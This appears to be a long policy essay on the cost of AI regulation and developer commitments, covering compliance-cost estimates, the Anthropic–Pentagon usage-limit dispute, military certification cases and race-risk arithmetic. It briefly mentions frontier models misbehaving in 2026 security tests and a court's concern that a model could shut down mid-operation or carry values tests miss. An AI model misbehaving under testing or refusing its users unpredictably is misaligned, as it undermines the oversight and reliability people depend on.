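A rule that gives outsiders formal power over a firm's decisions could discourage investment more than one that only adds costs. According to the "hold-up" argument, owners will not build a new factory if they expect someone else to capture part of the return. The argument also applies to trusts and other bodies that can overrule an AI developer's managers, if investors expect these bodies to block profitable products.

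Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, tested the argument in Germany, where corporations had long been required to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. A 1994 reform dropped this requirement for corporations with fewer than 500 employees founded after August of that year, but kept it for older ones. Similar corporations founded a few months apart could therefore permanently face different rules. Jäger and colleagues compared corporations founded before and after the reform. As a check, they made the same comparison for limited liability companies, which the reform didn't affect.

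Contrary to the hold-up argument, Jäger and colleagues found that corporations with workers on the board ended up with 40% to 50% more capital and paid no higher wages. They also found no clear effect on profits or the cost of borrowing. They suggest that regular contact between workers and owners may have made it easier to agree on investments.

The main weakness is that the two groups of corporations may differ in more than their boards. After the reform, founders who disliked worker representation could set up a corporation without it, and such founders may also have run their companies differently. Capital is also an imperfect measure of innovation, since a firm can buy more machines without inventing anything.

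Minority seats are also much weaker than a veto, because workers with a third of the votes can ask questions and argue but can't stop a decision that all the other directors support. NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* explains that the supervisory board does not manage day-to-day operations. Workers also benefit when their company grows, while a regulator or an independent trustee may not. The German result is therefore more reassuring about evaluators who sit inside an AI developer than about bodies that can halt a release.

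### Apps that left the store

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, applied to far smaller producers. It required app developers to ask permission before using personal data for purposes such as targeted advertising, and to let customers see, correct and erase their data, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*.

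Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, drove out about a third of available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that the law would reduce both app use and the benefit people get from apps by about a third in the long run.

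These numbers are much larger than the French ones, but the evidence that the law caused them is weaker because the study has no comparison group of apps that the law didn't affect. If Google was removing neglected apps at the same time, for example, those removals would look like an effect of GDPR. The estimate of a third is therefore probably too high.

Even if the estimate were right, it would apply mostly to people for whom a few days of legal work is a serious expense. For a company like Google, the same work costs almost nothing relative to its size. A rule that halves the number of newcomers could even help the leading companies by protecting them from competitors that might have overtaken them.

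### Porter's case for regulation

In 1995, the economists Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed rules can make firms more innovative. Pollution is often wasted material, so a firm that has to reduce it may discover a cheaper process it had never looked for. This is more likely if the rule sets a goal and the firm can choose how to reach it. Economists now call this the Porter hypothesis, and it implies that an AI developer could gain from a rule it would never have chosen.

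Some of the evidence for such gains comes from labour law. In research that Aghion and colleagues review, Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian used differences in when American states introduced protection against dismissal, and found that the protection increased innovation. They suggest that employees put more into a risky idea when their employer can't use the threat of dismissal to take the rewards. An employer might want to promise not to do this, but employees have less reason to believe a promise that the employer can withdraw. The law makes the promise binding, so both sides may gain.

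Other studies suggest that regulation can hold firms back. Autor, Kerr and Kugler examined the same American laws and found that employment and productivity fell. García-Vega, Kneller and Stiebale found that innovation increased after Spain relaxed a rule that applied only to firms above a certain size. So regulation can encourage innovation, but there is no good reason to expect it to do so on average.

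Anthropic's misuse classifiers partly fit Porter's argument. The company's engineers built them to meet its own commitments and soon made them far cheaper to run, but this work did not make the models more capable.

### What California and New York ask for

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The full requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

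No official estimate gives the cost of compliance for developers. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) estimates only the state's costs, including about $2 million a year for its justice department. It also quotes two groups with an obvious interest in the outcome. The Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, called the requirements minimal compared with what companies already did. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, objected to "impractical burdens" in an earlier version.

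Will Rinehart, a critic of New York's RAISE Act, asked several AI language models how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with it. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart reports answers ranging from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $200 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to $562,000.

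This method is closer to an educated guess than a measurement. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Rinehart had already used language models to estimate the hours companies would need to comply with a proposed federal reporting rule. The models' answers ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours per company, while the government's figures implied 333. The government had also relied on judgment, and industry groups thought its figure was much too low.

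The New York estimate may also be too high for the final law, which takes effect in January 2027, because it covered a bill that still required outside audits. Legislators later dropped that requirement. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a similar history for California's SB 53. Illinois has since approved a law that keeps mandatory outside evaluations. New York's final law is stricter than California's on incident reporting and requires reports within 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

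### The European estimates

Published estimates of the cost of complying with the European Union's AI Act vary widely because they cover different products. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites costs of up to €400,000, or as much as 17% of development costs, for some of the AI systems and models the law covers. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* cites an estimate by Germany's statistical office of roughly $600,000 initially and $100,000 a year afterwards for a "high-risk" system, a category that includes software for hiring or medical decisions. Such a system may cost only a few million euros to build, so a fixed compliance cost can be a large share of the total.

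The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, published the most detailed estimate of compliance costs for general-purpose models in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The analysis calculates the cost of internal and external evaluations, technical documentation and a quality management system, then compares this with the cost of the chips, other equipment, staff and energy needed to train and run a model.

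| Operations used in training | Investment per model | Compliance cost per model | Share of investment | Time for internal evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% | 3 months |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% | 4 months |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% | 5.3 months |

Some of The Future Society's assumptions overstate the burden. For instance, it used San Francisco salaries and assumed that companies would add five people to their existing testing teams. But its investment figure makes the burden look too small because it counts the full price of the chips, which a developer can use for more than one model. If five models shared the equipment, compliance would cost 0.32% of the investment in the largest model instead of 0.07%. The estimate also leaves out safeguards that companies were already using, and it covers the European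 Parliament's draft of the law, not the final text.

The final law relies on a voluntary code of practice to spell out what developers of the most capable models should do. According to CSIS, the code calls for outside evaluations unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. It gives no cost estimate. Developers that don't sign the code must still obey the law, and Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU for large general-purpose AI models* reports that regulators have been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover since August 2026. At the rate Anthropic was earning in the third quarter of 2026, 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

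### An hour of revenue, or five months

These estimated costs are very small for a frontier developer. Suppose it releases four models a year, pays €1.4 million for each under the European rules, and spends Rinehart's highest figure on each of the two American laws. At $1.20 to the euro, the total is about $7.9 million a year, which is roughly what Anthropic earned every hour in the third quarter of 2026.

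The total is also 0.33% of The Future Society's figure of €2 billion for investment in a single large model. If a developer took the whole amount out of a €2 billion research computing budget, Gan's square-root rule implies that its research would run about 0.17% slower, a loss of about 14 hours a year. Even if the cost estimates were ten times too low, the loss would be under a week a year.

Companies already do some of the work that AI laws require. CSIS observes that the laws that passed are the modest ones that mirror existing practice. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compares the draft code's safety measures with published documents from over a dozen companies, and CSIS reads the comparison as showing a great deal of agreement. But a law also makes existing practices harder to abandon. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own published framework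 can face a penalty, so a policy that used to be voluntary becomes binding, and developers may respond by promising less.

Money is probably the wrong thing to measure, because most of the potential harm to a developer's competitive position would come from delay. The Future Society estimates that internal evaluation of the largest model costs only about €644,000 but takes five people more than five months. If that work began after training and had to finish before release, the public model would arrive 5.3 months late, which is about 6.2 points of progress at the trend rate. A developer would presumably start earlier or assign more people, and only the release would have to wait.

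### From small firms to AI developers

The firms in these studies are mostly small. The average French firm had 29 employees, the German reform exempted corporations with fewer than 500, and many app developers are tiny. According to CSIS, only a handful of companies have the resources to keep building frontier models. These companies can spread legal and paperwork costs over billions of dollars of revenue. *Automated Compliance* (2026), a paper on how AI could take over some regulatory work, also acknowledges that large firms bear compliance costs more easily than startups. It suggests that some rules should take effect only once AI can do much of the compliance work, which would help smaller developers most.

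The French duties also work differently from most AI laws. A works council's budget grows with the payroll, so it reduces the reward for each further success. An incident-reporting system costs about the same whether a developer earns $1 billion or $60 billion. Once a developer passes SB 53's threshold, further growth adds little to its compliance costs, so the law does little to discourage innovation.

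A French manufacturer can stay at 49 employees to avoid the rules that start at 50 and still be a good business, but a leading AI developer that kept its models small to avoid a law would soon lose its lead. Companies just below the threshold have more reason to hesitate before crossing it, so AI laws may slow them more than the leading developers.

Because AI developers are racing each other, lost time does more harm to one of them than to a French manufacturer, but only if its rivals don't lose the same time. State and European laws come close to binding all rivals equally, because they also apply to competitors above the same thresholds that offer models in those markets.

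All of this concerns rules that add work or give others a say. Rules that take away the main input to research can do far more damage, as the limits on federal funding for stem cell research did. A law that capped the computing power developers could use for training would be more like those limits than like SB 53.

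## Constraints on suppliers and speed in defence

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two limits for the Pentagon. The limits bound only Anthropic, unlike a law, and the government had told the company in advance how it would respond if it kept them. The dispute is therefore a rare test of what a developer loses by keeping a unilateral commitment when a powerful customer objects. For a defence ministry, the more important question it raises is whether a supplier's limits slow down the armed forces that use its products.

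### Two limits and an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a set of versions made for national security work. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon worked with these terms for two years, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic one of the contracts it awarded to leading developers.

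That autumn, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government rejected any restrictions.

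On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either label it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. On 4 March his under secretary, Emil Michael, was still sending Amodei draft contract language and wrote that they were "very close here."

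### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | Any person |
| What the conduct is | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other manipulation |
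| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Designation set aside, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin had already suspended the measures in March. In August she ruled that they were unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute reached the press. In a four-page memorandum, the government's only explanation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Lin also found that Anthropic had been entitled to a hearing before the government acted, and that the company did not fit the law's definition of a risk.

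The appeals court in Washington disagreed about the motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. The majority also read the 2018 law as requiring no bad intent. It reasoned that a supplier "manipulates" a product by shaping how the product works, and that training Claude to behave in certain ways is enough. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

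The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the two courts did not contradict each other on the definitions. But they reached opposite conclusions about whether the government was punishing speech. Lin had more evidence of retaliation to weigh, because her case included Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on all business with contractors, both announced on social media.

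On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would agree. His reason was that it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the government since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026). Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). For now, Anthropic remains shut out of the Pentagon's supply chain but can sell to the rest of the government.

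### Did the limits slow Anthropic?

The limits used no chips and took no researchers off other work. On Claude Gov they were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing its terms, so enforcement added no overhead. The limits could slow development only indirectly, if the government's reaction left Anthropic with less money, staff or management time.

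Anthropic lost business. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's later claim that it had already lost billions. Both figures come from Anthropic, which was trying to show a court how badly it had been hurt. Lin's injunction also suspended the broadest measures after four weeks.

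Even a loss of billions would have slowed Anthropic's research only a little. A loss of $3 billion a year would have been about 4.5% of its revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic had bought 4.5% fewer chips as a result, Gan's square-root rule implies that its research would have run about 2.3% slower, a loss of 0.3 points a year on the Epoch index. It may not have bought any fewer chips, because it had far more than $3 billion in cash.

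Anthropic still completed its record share sale and kept improving its models quickly. A leading developer therefore doesn't have to accept the Pentagon's terms to remain one, although these facts don't show what would have happened without the dispute. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts could have gone bankrupt.

### Did they slow the armed forces?

While the limits applied, they seem to have hindered the armed forces very little. Anthropic said that, apart from the argument over the restrictions, government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance, and the government did not dispute this. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting. The government's evidence contained no example of a military operation that Anthropic had stopped or delayed.

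Michael's memorandum did raise one operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in it. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Still, a commander who hears that a supplier is asking questions about one raid might reasonably wonder whether it will object to the next.

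Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders offered exceptions to the two limits if the Pentagon called for permission in real time. Such a call could easily take longer than a missile takes to arrive. This is the clearest way the limits could have slowed a military decision, although no one has shown that it happened. The Pentagon could avoid the problem by not relying on Claude for those tasks, but then it would need another system.

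The argument over the limits delayed Claude's addition to GenAI.mil, which had still not happened when the talks collapsed in February, several months after they began. Both sides share responsibility, because either could have ended the delay by giving way.

Removing Claude was probably much more disruptive than using it under the two limits. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems and told them to write the ban into supplier contracts. Trade associations supporting Anthropic told the court that their members had lost contracts and had to re-engineer products to keep their defence work, but they gave no total cost. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* summarises government statements that made one of the two designations narrower than contractors had feared. Under that designation, contractors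 could keep using Claude for other customers, and even as a general tool for writing military software, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

Approving a new supplier also takes time. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance had taken 18 months, although the Pentagon could turn to companies it had already vetted. How much capability it gave up depends on how close those companies' models were to Anthropic's. OpenAI matched Fable 5.2 within weeks of its release, so the Pentagon lost little by switching, as long as the replacement was in place and worked with its systems. It would lose more if one developer pulled well ahead and refused its terms.

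The government did not fully carry out the ban. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model in April.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. The contract excerpt it published allows all lawful purposes but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater."

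OpenAI obtained written limits close to Anthropic's two. The main difference is that the Pentagon can loosen OpenAI's limit on weapons without the company's agreement, because the Pentagon writes its own policy on human control. That makes the limit much less binding on the customer than Anthropic's, but it also let OpenAI keep the contract.

Google had once gone further than either company. In 2018, thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google then let its Maven contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. The promise was a published policy that Google could easily drop, and it did so in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two senior executives, explained the change by citing global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that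 democracies should lead.

Google's pledge didn't obviously slow either the company or the Pentagon. Other contractors took over Google's work on Maven, and the programme grew. Google withdrew from the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract in 2018, partly because of its new principles, but the Pentagon later cancelled that contract. In 2022, with the pledge still in force, Google won a share of the replacement contract, which was worth up to $9 billion. Google also built its first Gemini models under the pledge.

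Dropping the pledge brought Google no immediate advantage over Anthropic either. Google's Pentagon contract of July 2025 had the same maximum value as Anthropic's, even though Anthropic kept its two limits. Google gained more in December, when its Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil while Anthropic was still negotiating. Limits like Anthropic's put a supplier at a disadvantage only when the Pentagon insisted on having none.

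### Can a military rely on a supplier that may refuse?

The Pentagon's first argument is that an elected president commands the armed forces, within laws that Congress passes and courts interpret. On this view, if a company can forbid a lawful use of a tool the armed forces depend on, its unelected executives have taken over part of that command. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations.

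Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied in court that the government can choose not to buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A company that declines a sale is not giving anyone orders, and this answer seems enough while several companies offer models of similar quality. It is weaker if only one company has the best model, because the refusal then removes a capability the government cannot buy elsewhere. It is also weaker once the armed forces have built their systems around a product, so a supplier that wants to set limits should do so before then.

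Reliability is the more practical concern. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about whether its product will work when needed. Thayer's organisation, the America First Policy Institute, supports the administration, but the appeals court's majority also took seriously the possibility that a constrained model could shut down during an operation.

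The evidence suggests that a supplier cannot disrupt the use of a model it has already delivered. Once the Pentagon has a copy of Claude, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or switch it off, and the government eventually stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before anyone uses it in operations.

But the majority answered that the armed forces can't keep using the same version for ever. A model frozen for a year falls well behind the best available, so the Pentagon has to keep accepting new versions, and each one may reflect the developer's values in ways that tests miss. This problem is serious and applies to every developer, because a company that accepts "all lawful uses" in a contract can still train its next model differently. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose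 workings people can't inspect, and said the difference between Anthropic and other developers was trust.

The Pentagon has some reason to distrust a supplier that has announced moral objections to a use, because that supplier may be more likely to build them into a model than one that has not. But a supplier that states its objections openly lets the Pentagon plan around them, and punishing it gives other suppliers a reason to keep theirs quiet. The Pentagon could protect itself better by keeping at least two suppliers ready, testing for unexpected refusals, and securing the right to use an approved version for a fixed period after any dispute.

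### What the limits might protect

Anthropic also defends its limits partly on grounds of reliability. A developer knows from training and testing where its model fails, and a language model that occasionally misreads a situation could kill the wrong people if nobody checks its decisions. Keeping an unready tool out of a weapon doesn't meaningfully slow the armed forces, because a weapon that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, or friends from enemies, isn't fit for use.

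The Pentagon can reply that its own testers know far more than Anthropic about combat, and that a general ban covers uses that might be safe, such as shooting down incoming drones over an empty sea. This reply is strongest if the developer shares what it knows and the Pentagon carries out the tests. A limit that ended once a model passed an agreed test would address much of the Pentagon's objection, and would be more like a conditional pause rule than a permanent ban.

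A contract that permits "all lawful uses" protects people from surveillance only as far as the law does, and AI could combine records that the government may lawfully obtain into detailed profiles of millions of people. Defenders of the Pentagon's position can say that Congress should fix this, since a contract binds only one supplier and is a poor substitute for a statute. They are right about the long term, but in the meantime the supplier still has to decide whether to sell, and a limit that Congress could override interferes only modestly with democratic government.

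Both the government and developers claim public consent. The government has an electoral mandate, but voters have seldom been asked about autonomous weapons. Developers also need the consent of their own staff. Protests at Google led the company to abandon a defence contract. In 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, as did groups of former service secretaries and retired officers. Limits could speed up the armed forces if they make engineers more willing to do defence work. No one has measured how many engineers feel this way, and others may join a company because it will work with the military on any lawful task.

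Punishing suppliers for setting limits could also leave the armed forces with fewer suppliers. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the appeals ruling creates risk for commercial technology firms that want defence work. CCIA is a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, and its prediction is so far untested. Judge Henderson similarly wrote in her dissent that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

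### Submarines and the cost of certification

These arguments do not show how much time checks take in defence. Weapons programmes have a much longer record than military AI, and the best-known example of a strict check that lasted is the one on the US Navy's submarines.

On 10 April 1963, the submarine *Thresher* sank during a test dive with 129 people aboard. Navy investigators thought a pipe joint had probably burst, although some later analysts believe an electrical failure came first. During the boat's last months in the shipyard, inspectors had tested about 145 joints with a new ultrasonic method and found roughly 14% below standard, but they did not test the thousands of others.

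The Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a certification programme for the parts that keep water out of a submarine and let it surface after flooding. For each part, the builder must produce recorded evidence, such as a measurement or test result, that the material and the work meet the standard. The project manager responsible for cost and schedule can't waive a requirement unless separate technical and safety authorities agree. A new submarine can't begin sea trials until it is certified.

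Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Since then it has lost one, the *Scorpion*, in 1968, which had not received full SUBSAFE certification. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of SUBSAFE, since most of the earlier losses came before the end of the Second World War and submarines had already become safer.

SUBSAFE caused delays at first, lengthening major overhauls from nine months to as many as 36 by one widely repeated account. To get the *Scorpion* back to sea sooner, the Navy gave it a shortened overhaul in 1967 and postponed some of the safety work. The submarine sank the following year with 99 men aboard. Nobody has established why, so the sinking can't be attributed to the postponed work.

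The programme's later history suggests that builders can learn to work quickly under a strict check. They delivered the submarine *New Hampshire* eight months early in 2008 and the *Mississippi* about a year early in 2012, both with full certification. Submarine construction has since fallen badly behind schedule, which officials mainly attribute to shortages of workers and parts. SUBSAFE applied in both periods, so it can't explain the difference. Its narrow scope also helps, because it covers only flooding and recovery. Certifying everything on board would take far longer and might make inspectors less attentive to the parts that can sink the boat.

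### Building the F-35 before testing it

The F-35 fighter programme put speed ahead of checks. The Pentagon began buying production aircraft in 2007, when flight testing had barely started, and developmental flight tests lasted until 2018. In 2012 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, called the decision to start production so early "acquisition malpractice."

Testers kept finding faults after production had begun, including cracks in structural parts, so mechanics had to modify finished aircraft. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported an estimate of about $1.7 billion for this rework. It also calculated that the Pentagon would buy 289 aircraft for $57.8 billion before developmental flight testing ended. The rework is about 3% of that sum, less than the programme's reputation might suggest.

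The lost time was probably more serious. In 2012 the Pentagon postponed buying 179 aircraft, partly to avoid building more that would need repairs. The same problem returned with a later upgrade, when the Pentagon refused new aircraft for a year from July 2023 because their software was not ready. The auditors found that the aircraft delivered in 2024 were on average 238 days late.

But early production also got the F-35 into service sooner. The Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready for combat in July 2015, nearly three years before the developmental flight tests ended. The Pentagon didn't approve full-rate production until March 2024, when the manufacturer had already delivered almost a thousand aircraft. If the Pentagon had waited until then to have any built, the armed forces would have gone without the F-35 for almost nine more years. The early aircraft did have limited abilities,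 however, and some were expensive to update.

Whether a check saves time overall depends on how much harder a fault is to fix later. If a check finds every fault, it saves time on average when

chance of a fault × (time to fix it late − time to fix it early) > time the check takes

Suppose a check takes three months, and a fault takes two months to fix before production but 14 months afterwards. Catching the fault early saves 12 months, so the check saves time on average if the chance of a fault is above 25%. A new fighter jet is almost certain to have serious faults, so early testing is worthwhile. Long checks on AI models are harder to justify by time saved alone, because a developer can replace a flawed model everywhere at once, as Anthropic did when it repaired Fable 5's safeguards in under three weeks. They are easier to justify if the model controls weapons, because a fault could kill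 people before the developer fixes it.

### The review for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has its own check, which partly overlaps with Anthropic's limit. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not ban autonomous weapons, but three senior officials must approve one before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon must pass a second review before it is fielded, in which the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering.

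The officials check whether the design lets people keep appropriate control, whether tests show that the system works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and whether its use would comply with the laws of war. Many systems don't need the review, including weapons that attack only targets a person has selected and supervised systems that defend ships and bases from sudden attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

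The 2023 version was still in force in early 2026, when OpenAI's contract cited it. But it is a policy, so a Secretary can rewrite it as long as he tells Congress. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 also set up a board that can waive requirements that slow AI projects, unless a statute imposes them. The review is therefore much easier to remove than SUBSAFE, which has decades of practice and the memory of a lost crew behind it.

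No official has publicly named a weapon that the review delayed. This is weak evidence that the review caused no delays, because the Pentagon does not publish which systems it has reviewed or how long the reviews took. In 2024 Congress began requiring regular reports on approvals, which could eventually settle the question. The directive may also have discouraged some projects before they reached the reviewers. Officials said the 2023 revision was partly meant to correct a belief within the armed forces that the policy prohibited autonomous weapons.

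The Pentagon's Replicator programme offers some indirect evidence. In August 2023, officials promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years, and said the programme would follow the directive. By the deadline they had fielded hundreds. The causes given in press accounts were unreliable systems, high prices, slow manufacturing and software that could not coordinate different makers' drones. People involved in the programme would have had good reason to mention the review if it had been a major obstacle.

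Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare could slow the armed forces only where the directive had not already done so. To be delayed by the limit, a weapon would have to rely on Claude, pass the senior review or qualify for an exemption, and have no acceptable substitute. In February 2026 the Pentagon had not identified any such weapon, and Hegseth was telling Anthropic that he had many other vendors.

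## How much delay is acceptable in advanced AI

Hegseth could afford to lose Anthropic because other developers were ready to replace it. The same fact underlies the main argument against binding any AI developer:

1. The commitment slows the developer.
2. A rival then takes the lead.
3. That rival is more dangerous than the developer.
4. So the commitment raises the total risk.

The first premise is false for most rules now in force. By available estimates, complying with American and European AI laws delays a leading developer's research by less than a day a year. A supporter of the argument can reply that such rules also do little to reduce the worst dangers. A promise not to train a model until state hackers can't steal it might do more, but it could stop a developer for years. So the premise is true of some of the most important commitments.

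How long a developer can be delayed before a rival takes the lead depends on the rival. OpenAI matched Claude Fable 5.2 within weeks, so Anthropic could lose a lead like that in a single six-week pause. The best Chinese models trail by some months, so a rule that binds every American developer can delay them all for much longer before a foreign rival takes the lead.

The third premise mixes the danger of an authoritarian government having powerful AI with the danger of people losing control of AI altogether. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules and norms that govern it. This is a reason to worry about authoritarian governments, but not about OpenAI. For loss of control, a developer's care matters more than its nationality. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic misbehaved in security tests in 2026, so neither company can easily show that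 the other is much more dangerous, though each has an interest in thinking so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even the standard Anthropic aims for "woefully inadequate". If he is right, the world loses less when a slightly more careless company overtakes Anthropic.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the commitment may also make the developer's own AI safer. If only the winner's AI can cause a disaster and rivals don't change their behaviour, the commitment lowers the total risk when

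chance of winning with the commitment × fall in own risk > fall in chance of winning × rival's extra risk

In Gan's model of competing companies, halving one developer's research share cut its chance of winning from 33% to 27%. If that developer's AI had a 30% chance of causing a disaster and its rivals' AI had a 40% chance, this drop would add 0.6 percentage points to the total risk. To offset that, the commitment would have to lower the developer's own risk by about 2.2 points, or by about 6.7 points if the rivals' risk were 60%. These risks are invented, but the comparison suggests that restraint raises the total risk only if the rivals are much more dangerous or the safeguard is nearly useless.

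### A lead as a budget of time

A country that leads in AI can use some of its lead for safety. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its nearest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely. Gan (2026) explains in *Agreements Have a Clock* why catching up would take longer than the length of the lead.

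The rival advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, for example by copying its methods. Copying is fast while there is a lot to copy. Once the leader stops, the gap closes and the rival has less and less to learn from it, so the rival has to cover the last stretch mostly by itself. If the rival was keeping pace before the leader stopped, then

catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

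where u is the rival's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. A rival that copies nothing catches up in exactly the length of the lead. For a six-month lead to last 12 months, u has to be about 3.9, which means that copying supplies 80% of the rival's progress. Nobody has measured that share. Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's two figures, which are themselves judgments.

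Suppose the leader stops all capability research for six weeks. That uses about 11.5% of the 12-month budget but closes about 21% of the capability gap, because the rival copies fastest at the beginning. If the leader then resumes its old speed, the rival has less to copy than before and falls further behind again. In the simple version of the model behind the formula, the leader regains half of its lost lead in a little over five months. If the rival had relied only on its own research, the same pause would have used 23% of a six-month lead, and the leader would not have regained that 23%.

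A pause that stops only part of the work uses up less of the acceptable delay. The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay set progress back by two to three days, or under 1% of a year.

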